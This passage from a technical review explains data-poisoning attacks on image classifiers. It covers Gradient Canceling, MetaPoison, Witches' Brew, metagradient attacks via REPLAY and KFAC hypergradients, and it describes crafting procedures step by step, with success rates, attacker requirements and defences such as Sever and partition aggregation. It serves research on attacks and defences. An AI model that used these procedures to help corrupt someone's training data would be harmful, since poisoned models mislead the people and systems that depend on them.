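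Attacks also transferred better than in 2017. Images crafted against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the attack aimed directly at logistic regression (2.79). They lowered the accuracy of the three-layer network by 1.47 points. Images crafted against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. The more complex surrogate transferred better here, whereas linear surrogates had transferred best in the spam and ransomware tests.

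Wrong labels alone barely lowered the networks' accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the three-layer network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network lost 0.07. This makes sense if they spread the wrong labels over all the other digits, since the correct label would still be the most common one for every kind of image. It would be hard to explain if they used the fixed rule from their main comparison, because a network trained on equal numbers of 1s labelled 1 and 1s labelled 9 has no basis for favouring the correct label. Either way, the resistance of networks to scattered wrong labels helps explain why the 2017 points, which were little more than mislabelled digits, had so little effect on the convolutional network.

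### Choosing the damage first

A TGDA attacker still has to work out how each change to the data will affect the victim's model. Gradient Canceling, the 2023 attack that Lu and colleagues also used on logistic regression, avoids this because the attacker first picks the bad parameters and then looks for data that would make training converge to them.

As with logistic regression, Lu and colleagues found the bad parameters by altering a trained model's weights directly, limiting the size of the change relative to the weights. Changes half as large as the weights lowered the accuracy of the three-layer network by about 20 points and that of the convolutional network by about 25. TGDA had changed the weights of these networks by 0.55 and 0.74 times their size, but had lowered their accuracy by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. TGDA's poisoning points therefore moved the networks a long way, but in directions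 that did little harm.

Call the bad parameters w*. The clean data's average gradient at w* is some vector G_clean, which is not zero, so training on clean data alone would move away from w*. Let G_p be the average gradient of the poisoning points at w*, and let ε be their number divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker wants

r = G_clean + ε G_p

to be zero, and adjusts the poisoning images to shrink ½‖r‖². The gradient of this quantity for one image is proportional to M r, the same product the back-gradient needs at each backward step, with r in place of u. The attacker needs no Hessian. The images start as random genuine ones and keep their labels.

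Even when r reaches zero, a network trained from random starting weights could settle somewhere other than the target, because its objective has many flat points. In practice, networks trained with the number of poisoning points given by the threshold formula came close to the target. The convolutional network lost 23.77 points, compared with 24.78 for the target, and the three-layer network lost 19.05, compared with 20.03.

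An attacker will seldom have that many points, so this table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with smaller budgets. "Clipped" means the pixels stay in the range of genuine images, and Sever is the defence described earlier, which deletes points with unusual gradients.

| Victim | Points added, relative to clean data | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Clipped | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
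| Three-layer network | 3% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Three-layer network | 100% | 5.49 | 12.05 | 6.53 | 6.11 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 4.76 | 23.80 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At 3%, the clipped attack did about five times as much damage to the convolutional network as TGDA and more than fifty times as much as the back-gradient attack. The convolutional network had been the harder of the two networks to poison in every earlier comparison, but under the clipped attack it was the easier. Its resistance in 2022 was therefore due more to weak attacks than to the network itself.

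Sever had a considerable advantage in these tests because it deleted exactly as many points as the attacker had added. Lu and colleagues also tried Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains many models on separate slices of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With 1,200 slices and poisoning points equal to 0.8% of the data, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But splitting the data had already lowered accuracy without an attack from 99.13% to 95.53%, so the victim would have been better off undefended. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression, where it lowered accuracy without an attack by one point but recovered more than three points under attack.

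Gradient Canceling assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and clean data. Its effectiveness also seems to depend on the dataset. In a 2025 comparison on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that it did far less damage than their own attack.

### How many points a target needs

In two-class logistic regression, the limit of about 0.28 on how hard a poisoning point can push the weights comes from the shape of the log-loss. Give the classes the labels 1 and −1, multiply each example by its label, and let t be its score, w* · x. A correctly classified example then has a positive t. Its gradient, multiplied by w*, is

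−t / (1 + eᵗ).

A positive value means that the example pulls the weights towards zero, and a negative value means that it pushes them outwards. The pull has no upper limit, because a badly misclassified example can have a very large negative t. The push is limited, because the expression never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. Examples with a higher score fit so well that they hardly affect training.

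At w*, the pull of the clean data and the push of the poisoning points have to cancel. If the clean data's average pull is c, the attacker needs

ε ≥ τ = c / 0.28,

or any number of points at all if c is negative. Calculating τ takes one gradient and no training.

Lu and colleagues give an example with three points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 are positive and the point at 0 is negative. No linear model can separate them, and the best one ignores position and gives every input a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or a probability of 2/3 for the positive class. Suppose the attacker wants to double the score to 1.39, a probability of 0.8. At that score, each positive point pushes the score up with a force of 0.2, and the negative point pulls it down with a force of 0.8. The average downward force is (0.8 − 0.4)/3 = 0.133, and multiplying it by the score of 1.39 gives c = 0.185. The threshold is therefore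 about 0.66 poisoning points per clean point, so the attacker needs two for the three clean points.

The attacker has gained nothing, because both models classify every input as positive. The threshold depends on the target model's confidence, but the model's accuracy does not. An attacker can exploit this by shrinking the target's weights. Halving the weights of ten-class logistic regression lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With poisoning points equal to 3% of the data and no clipping, the loss of accuracy then rose from 23 to 44 percentage points. On the convolutional network, it rose from 9.6 to 12.0 percentage points.

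In a two-class test with 200 artificial points, the formula worked almost perfectly. Every target model had 0% accuracy, and Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% once the number of poisoning points passed the threshold.

With ten classes, the limit on the push rises from 0.28 to about 1.10, which makes the threshold about four times smaller. Lu and colleagues report the two-class threshold anyway because it predicted their results better. One of their own experiments shows that it is not a true minimum. They calculated a threshold of 2.33 for a logistic-regression model that TGDA had produced with as many poisoning points as clean ones (ε = 1). If that model's training converged, the real minimum is at most 1. The ten-class formula gives 0.59, which is consistent with this. For networks, the formula covers only the last layer, so an attacker who passes the threshold may still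 fail to reach the target.

By the ten-class formula, reaching the target for logistic regression requires poisoning points equal to at least 29% of the clean data. That is about three times the number that had already caused most of the accuracy loss.

### Attacks with even fewer points

Two later attacks start from harmful gradients instead of harmful parameters. They use gradient inversion, a technique developed to reconstruct private training images, which searches for an input whose gradient matches a given one. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, used it to turn malicious gradients into training examples. They reduced neural networks to random-guess accuracy with as little as 1% poisoned data, in what they describe as a worst-case scenario.

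*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets a weakness of the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient passes through it and it may never recover. Li and colleagues put a local copy of a network into a state that favours this failure, then used gradient inversion to make images that match the training gradients in that state. They added 200 of these images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 MNIST images, shuffled the data, and trained a new fully connected network on the mixture.

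After five passes through the data, accuracy was between 86% and 88% in most of their tests, compared with 96% for clean training. This is far more damage than Gradient Canceling did to a fully connected network, and the ratio of poisoning points to clean data was only about a ninth as large. But the evidence is weak. Each condition had a single run, some of the poisoned networks returned to nearly normal accuracy within the five passes, and the rest might have done so with longer training. Adding 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, did less lasting harm than adding 200. Li and colleagues also measured only overall accuracy, and a network that stopped recognising one digit altogether would lose about ten points too.

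## Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10

The digit experiments did not show whether an attacker can usefully differentiate through the training of a larger network. Most later work tests this on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles. Training a network on CIFAR-10 may take 80,000 steps. The victim also draws the starting weights and image order at random after the attacker has finished, so poisoning points computed by differentiating through one training run may work only for that run.

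### Two steps through 24 networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, unrolled only two training steps, but did so for 24 networks at once. In their targeted attack, the attacker picks one test image, such as a particular bird, and a wrong label for it, such as "dog", then alters some of the dog photographs in the training set and leaves their labels correct. Each pixel value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the colours may also shift slightly, so the altered images still look like ordinary photographs of dogs.

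To measure success, the attacker uses a loss that falls below zero when a network gives the bird the label "dog". The procedure is:

1. Train 24 networks from different random starting weights, and stop them at different stages, from no training at all to 23 passes through the data.
2. Copy each network and train the copy for two steps on data that include the poisoning points.
3. Compute the loss for the bird on each copy, average the 24 results, and differentiate the average back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisoning points.
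4. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers this loss, and pull any that have gone too far back to the limit.
5. Discard the copies and train the 24 original networks for one more pass. Give any network that has reached the last stage new random weights and start it again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 sixty times.

Step 3 is the backward pass of the back-gradient attack with T = 2. Two steps take so little memory that the attacker can store all the intermediate parameters instead of recomputing them. The staggered networks replace the long training run because each poisoning point has to push a network towards the wrong answer at whatever stage of training the network encounters it.

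### Why not unroll further?

Huang and colleagues unroll two steps, compared with the 60 to 200 that Muñoz-González and colleagues used, and give three reasons. First, they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error of a truncated gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Second, they cite Maclaurin and colleagues' finding that numerical errors grow with each backward step. Third, they argue that the exact gradient of one run is the wrong thing to compute, because the victim's run will have different starting weights and batches, and that a short unrolling keeps the points from fitting one run too closely.

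The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because an exponential decrease can be very slow. In the nearly flat direction from the earlier example, sixty steps recover about 11% of the implicit gradient, and two steps recover about 0.4%. A large network has a great many such directions in its parameter space.

Their own experiments support the third reason better. Points crafted on a single network had almost no effect on newly trained victims, and the success rate rose with the number of networks until it levelled off at about 24. The attack succeeded 51% of the time when the 24 networks kept their original starting weights throughout, and 60% when they restarted with new ones. The number of unrolling steps mattered less. One step was clearly worse than two, two to nine gave about the same result, and twelve was slightly better. Longer unrolling therefore did no harm in the range they tested,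 and they chose two steps mainly to save computation. They did not test runs as long as those of 2017.

The two steps also don't need to reach the attacker's goal. In a test with poisoned frogs and a target aeroplane, the average loss fell from about 9 to about 4 while the attacker crafted the points, but never went below zero, so two steps of training on them were not enough to make a model classify the aeroplane as a frog. Victim models that trained on the points for 200 passes often made this mistake, because the small effects of each step added up. The points also kept improving after the average loss had stopped falling, so an attacker cannot use that loss to judge how well they work.

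### One image or all of them

Huang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the poisoned data, in which the altered photographs replaced their originals. They counted an attack as a success only if the target received the chosen label. With 1% of the training data poisoned (500 photographs), the success rate was between 40% and 90% for three kinds of network and two pairs of classes. It was 72% for a 20-layer network and the pair dog and bird. The success rate fell steeply as the poisoned fraction dropped from 1% to 0.1%, but even a single altered dog photograph occasionally worked. The networks' overall accuracy hardly changed when less than 10% of the data was poisoned, so a victim who checks only the validation error would not notice the attack.

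An earlier approach, feature collision, alters a training image until a network's last hidden layer represents it almost exactly as it represents the target. It works if the victim fine-tunes a network that the attacker knows, but it never succeeded when the victim trained from scratch. MetaPoison did better in both settings. With fine-tuning, altering about 25 of the 50,000 training images was enough for it to succeed every time.

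The poisoning points also worked when the victim used other training settings or another type of network. Points crafted on the 20-layer network succeeded more than 70% of the time against the other two types, while points crafted on one of those did much worse against the 20-layer network. Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides the network and its training settings, misclassified the target in more than 15% of cases at a poisoning fraction of 0.5%.

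Because the attacker can define any loss for the target, the same method can serve other goals. With poisoning points in all ten classes, 1% of the dataset in each, the networks gave the target bird the attacker's chosen wrong label 40–50% of the time. When altered birds made up 10% of the data, the attacker succeeded in every trial at making the networks stop recognising a particular bird.

The availability attack was much weaker than the attack on a single target. Huang and colleagues replaced the loss on one target with the average loss on random validation images, first of birds only and then of all classes, and the error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that this is because the same few points must raise the loss on many images at once. Unrolling only two training steps could also weaken the attack, since two steps give little information about how the entire network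 will end up after training. However, they tested longer unrolling only for the attack on a single target.

Crafting 500 points took about six hours on one GPU. That is acceptable for CIFAR-10, but the time grows with the size of the dataset because every round passes the full dataset through all 24 networks.

### Matching gradients instead of unrolling

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, a group that overlaps with the previous one, dropped unrolling altogether. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target image with the wrong label, and G_p the sum of the poisoning points' own training gradients. If the two point the same way, a victim who takes an ordinary training step on the points also takes a step towards misreading the target. The attacker therefore takes one network that has already been trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels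 to minimise

1 − (g · G_p) / (‖g‖ ‖G_p‖),

which is zero when the directions agree exactly. This is a close relative of unrolling a single step. After one step of size η, the poisoning points have changed the target's loss by about −η g · G_p, so one-step unrolling maximises the same product without dividing by the lengths. The division helps because the size of a network's gradients varies a great deal during training, while the attacker needs the points to work at every stage. The computation involves only the poisoning points, one target and one network, so its cost doesn't depend on the size of the clean dataset.

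Against an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by at most 16 per pixel value, the simpler attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Victims often shift and mirror the training images at random. In one test this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but applying the same random changes while crafting the points brought it back to 91%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 per pixel value made a newly trained 18-layer network misclassify the target 80% of the time. Crafting those points took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

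Outlier filters did little better than guessing at detecting these poisoned points, which lie among the genuine images even in the network's hidden layers. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model and adds noise to mask the remaining effect, reduced the attack's success rate. But getting that rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

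We learn little from either attack about the 2017 paper's aim of raising the error across all images, because a classifier that mislabels one bird image is still useful. To achieve that aim, the attacker must change the whole network, which may require knowing how the entire training run responds to the poisoned data.

### Exact gradients from saved checkpoints

Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through the full training run in 2025. They call the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any part of the training set-up, such as the training images, the choice of examples or the step sizes, a metagradient. The back-gradient of a poisoning point is one example. They compute metagradients with the same kind of backward pass as before, which needs the parameters and optimiser state, such as momentum, from each training step.

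Instead of storing every state or running training in reverse, their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and trains forwards again from the nearest one whenever it needs a state in between. A run of 1,000 steps illustrates this, with ten saved states at each level:

1. Train for 1,000 steps and save the state at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. To go back through the last hundred steps, load the state at step 900, train forwards again, and save the states at 910, 920 and so on up to 990.
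3. To go back through the last ten, load the state at 990, train forwards again, and save every state.
4. Do the backward pass for those ten steps, delete their states, load the state at 980, and continue in the same way.

The computer never holds more than about 30 states and runs fewer than 3,000 forward steps in total. For a million steps, the same scheme would need about 60 states and the equivalent of fewer than six training runs. With k saved states per level, a run of T steps needs about k log_k T states and log_k T runs. A larger k reduces the number of repeated runs but requires more storage. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the total compute for REPLAY at about that of training itself.

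Every training state comes from ordinary forward training, so the optimiser doesn't have to be reversible. However, the replayed steps must repeat the originals exactly, including the batches and the random changes to the images. One backward pass then computes the gradients for every poisoning point, which for 1,000 photographs means more than three million pixel values.

### When an exact gradient is no help

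An exact gradient describes what happens after an extremely small change. An attacker wants to change the images by a useful amount, and the gradient may say nothing about that. The function

f(z) = z + 0.01 sin(1000 z)

shows the problem. Over any long distance it rises by about as much as z does, so someone who wants a larger f should increase z. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000 z), which swings between −9 and 11. At z = 0.003 the slope is −8.9, and someone following it would go the wrong way. There is nothing inaccurate about this slope. It describes the ripples correctly, and the ripples don't matter.

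When an ordinary network is trained, a tiny change to one image can switch a hidden unit on or off. This slightly changes the next training step, and the differences multiply over thousands of steps. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen the same effect at large step sizes. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for this reason, gradients through standard training routines were of little use for optimisation, however precisely they computed them.

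They therefore measure how quickly the slope changes, and call the property metasmoothness. Let f(z) be the result of training with set-up z, let v be a direction in which to change the set-up, and let h be a step size. The average slope over one step is

Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h,

and the measure compares the slopes over two steps in a row:

|Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h.

A small value means the slope changes little from the start to one step later. For the rippled function, starting from z = 0 with steps of 0.001, the two slopes are 9.4 and 1.7, so the measure is about 7,700. Without the ripples, the measure would be zero. Computing it takes only three training runs, with set-ups z, z + hv and z + 2hv, and no metagradient.

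In practice, smoothness is measured on the trained parameters instead of a single result. Each parameter counts as +1 if it moved in the same direction in both steps and −1 if it didn't. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the size of each parameter's net movement over the two steps. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is smoother. Suppose three parameters move by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 in the first step and by 0.1, −0.1 and −0.15 in the second. Their net movements are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in size, and only the third changed direction, so the score is (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1) / 0.6, or about 0.67.

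With this score they could search for versions of a network whose training is smooth. Four changes helped:

- **Average pooling instead of max pooling.** Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small patches. The largest value in a patch can jump from one position to another after a tiny change, and the average cannot.
- **Batch normalisation before the activation function.** Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values across the images in a batch. Many networks apply it at a different point in the layer.
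- **Smaller outputs.** They scaled down the scores from the last layer before the softmax, which makes the network's predictions less extreme.
- **More units per layer.** In a wider network, each unit probably has less influence on the result.

The smoothed network attacked in the paper reached about 92% accuracy on clean data, slightly below the standard version's 92.8%. Anyone repeating the work has to resolve inconsistencies between the paper's main text and appendix. The output scaling factor is 10 in the main text but 0.125 in the appendix, and the network trained for 12 passes through the data according to one and 18 according to the other.

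### The 2025 availability attack

The attack is the 2017 error-generic attack on a much larger scale. The victim trains a small residual network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker replaces 1,000 of them, a poisoning fraction of 2.5%, and adjusts the replacements to raise the validation loss while keeping their pixels in the valid range. In each round, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on the current data, computes the metagradient with REPLAY, and updates all 1,000 images together. The new starting weights serve the same purpose as the restarts in MetaPoison.

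| Training data | Smoothed network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 92.8% |
| With Gradient Canceling points | above 91% | not reported |
| With metagradient points | 78% | 82.6% |

Gradient Canceling, the strongest of the earlier attacks on digit networks, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same pixel limits. The metagradient attack lowered it by about 14 points, nearly tripling the smoothed network's error. Its 1,000 poisoning points caused about 1,400 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images. The back-gradient attack on a convolutional network caused 11 extra mistakes on the full MNIST data, although CIFAR-10 is a harder task and leaves more room for errors.

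A victim has no reason to train a network that the attacker has made easy to differentiate, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained the standard version of the network on the same poisoned data. Its accuracy fell by 10.2 points (last column). The attack therefore keeps almost three quarters of its effect without any control over the victim's design. This makes the smoothed network a good surrogate learner, which fits the finding of Demontis and colleagues that smoother surrogates can lead gradient ascent to better points.

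One difference from 2017 makes the comparison less clean. Engstrom and colleagues optimised the labels of the poisoning points along with the pixels, while Muñoz-González and colleagues chose the labels at the start and kept them. An attacker can optimise a label by writing it as a list of ten weights y_1 to y_10, one for each class, with the log-loss

−Σ_k y_k log p_k,

where p_k is the model's probability for class k. The derivative with respect to y_k is −log p_k, so the backward pass can treat the weights like ten extra pixels. The attacker therefore doesn't have to pick each point's label in advance. Gradient Canceling did not have this freedom in the digit tests, where the images kept their original labels. Part of the gap between the two attacks on CIFAR-10 may come from the labels and not from the better gradient.

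### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must be able to repeat the victim's training, which requires the clean training images, the network's architecture (or a smoothed version of it), the optimiser and its settings, and the approximate length of training, but not the victim's random starting weights or the order of the images. The test on the standard network relaxes these requirements only partly, because the clean data stayed the same and the two networks differ in only a few layers.

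The attacker must also control labels. Someone who posts pictures on the web and waits for a company to collect and label them can't do this, so attacks that keep correct labels are more realistic for them. The attacker in the 2025 test was also free to use any valid pixel values, so the images didn't have to look like birds or ships. A victim who filters the data, as Paudice and colleagues proposed, might remove many of them. MetaPoison and *Witches' Brew* avoid this risk by limiting how much each image may change, but they achieve a much narrower goal.

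Each update to the poisoning points requires at least one complete training run of the victim's network, plus the replays and the backward pass. This is feasible for a small network on CIFAR-10, but for a model that takes weeks to train, an attacker would need many times as much computation as the victim used for training.

### Cheaper use of curvature

Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the generator-based attack on digit networks, avoids the long backward pass but has to solve the linear system H v = g at every step. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces the solver with an approximation of the inverse Hessian that takes less computation.

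Their approximation, KFAC, treats each layer of the network separately. Suppose a layer turns d₂ inputs into d₁ outputs through a matrix of weights. KFAC computes two small matrices. A, with d₂ rows and columns, records how the layer's inputs vary together across the data. B, with d₁ rows and columns, does the same for the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's block of the Hessian is then roughly the Kronecker product B ⊗ A, the large matrix made by multiplying every entry of B by the whole of A. To apply its inverse to a vector, the attacker arranges the vector as a matrix V with the shape of the layer's weights and computes

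B⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, the exact block would have more than six billion entries, while A and B together have about 625,000.

KFAC saves computation by ignoring how weights in different layers affect each other, leaving out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs, and replacing an average of products with a product of averages. It also adds a small constant to the diagonals of A and B to make their inverses stable. Liao and colleagues argue that this is still better than the usual practice of stopping the solver after a few rounds or unrolling one step. One-step unrolling is equivalent to replacing H with the identity matrix, so it treats steep and flat directions alike.

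They checked the accuracy on linear regression problems with 100 data points, where the exact answer is available. The relative error of KFAC was 0.8% with 10, 100 or 500 parameters. Ten rounds of the conjugate gradient method did better with 10 and 100 parameters but had an error of 7.8% with 500. This test favors KFAC because its simplifications introduce no error in linear regression with squared error, leaving only sampling noise. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, so the results of actual attacks are more informative.

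The CIFAR-10 experiments used TGDA, with its usual solver and with KFAC, to craft poisoning points equal to 3% of the data. They also included BOME, a bilevel optimization method that uses no second derivatives, and label flipping. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, with the crafting time in brackets.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | BOME | TGDA, usual solver | TGDA with KFAC |
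|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 1.52 | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 0.05 | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 0.17 | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) |

KFAC made the attack 1.7 to 2.7 times as damaging and also faster, especially on the largest network. The usual solver's results on MNIST almost match the original TGDA results, which supports both. On the fully connected network, the attack with KFAC does slightly more damage than Gradient Canceling with clipped pixels (3.25 points). On logistic regression, it does about half as much damage as the clipped attack, which did 11 points. These comparisons across papers are rough because Liao and colleagues did not run Gradient Canceling or the metagradient attack.

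On CIFAR-10, a loss of 3.44 points is small next to the 14 points of the metagradient attack, but the two victims are very different. The convolutional network here classifies only 64% of clean images correctly, and its attacker adjusted a generator network instead of the images. Liao and colleagues take the smaller losses of the two networks as a sign that complex models are less vulnerable. The same inference from earlier attacks on digits proved wrong when a stronger attack was developed, and the 2025 results give more reason to doubt it.

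They also tried KFAC on unlearnable examples, an availability attack that slightly changes every training image so that a model trained on them performs poorly on unmodified images. Each pixel could change by up to 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker crafted the changes against a small convolutional network, and the victims were a network of the same kind and an 18-layer network.

| Method | Accuracy of 18-layer network | Accuracy of small network | Crafting time |
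|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.36% | 86.89% | none |
| Implicit gradient, conjugate gradient method | 78.23% | 57.32% | 11.5 h |
| BOME | 48.09% | 26.34% | 2.2 h |
| Implicit gradient with KFAC | 42.33% | 22.96% | 3.8 h |
| Error minimisation | 32.71% | 21.83% | under 0.5 h |

Better curvature information again made a large difference between otherwise similar methods. But the most effective method, error minimisation, makes the images very easy to fit instead of solving a bilevel problem, which leaves the network little to learn from them. When the attacker can change every image, this takes less computation and is more effective than differentiating through the victim's training, much as gradient matching beat unrolling for a single target.

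### Later uses of exact gradients

Most research that builds on REPLAY has purposes other than attack. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test privacy protections. An auditor adds examples called canaries to the training data and checks whether their presence can be detected from the trained model. If it can, the protection is weaker than promised. The auditor uses metagradients to make the canaries as detectable as possible, which is the same calculation a poisoning attacker does with a different objective.

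In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom use the same gradients to predict how a model's output would change without some of its training data. They give every training example a weight of 1 and compute the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, they add up the group's derivatives and reverse the sign. If two examples have derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1, removing both should lower the output by 0.2. A single metagradient is enough for any group, and the predictions come close to the results of retraining.

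A victim with trusted validation images could use this as a defence by computing how much each training example adds to the validation loss and deleting the worst. But predicting the effect of deleting them all requires assuming that their individual effects add up, which is a much stronger assumption for 1,000 points that an attacker has optimised together than for a few ordinary examples.

These uses also need smooth training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of such predictions depends on the training recipe, and that the exact computation can overflow over a full run. The computation multiplies the vector it passes backwards at every step and never rescales it. With a step size of 0.1, the vector's component along a direction where the training objective has curvature −1 grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and after about 930 steps it exceeds the largest number a 32-bit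 format can hold.

Bouaziz and colleagues' gradient-inversion attack, which does not use metagradients, succeeded with several optimisers, even against a defence designed to block malicious gradients. They found that its poisoning points were less effective overall than sending the malicious gradients directly, because a data point can produce only some of the gradients an attacker might want.
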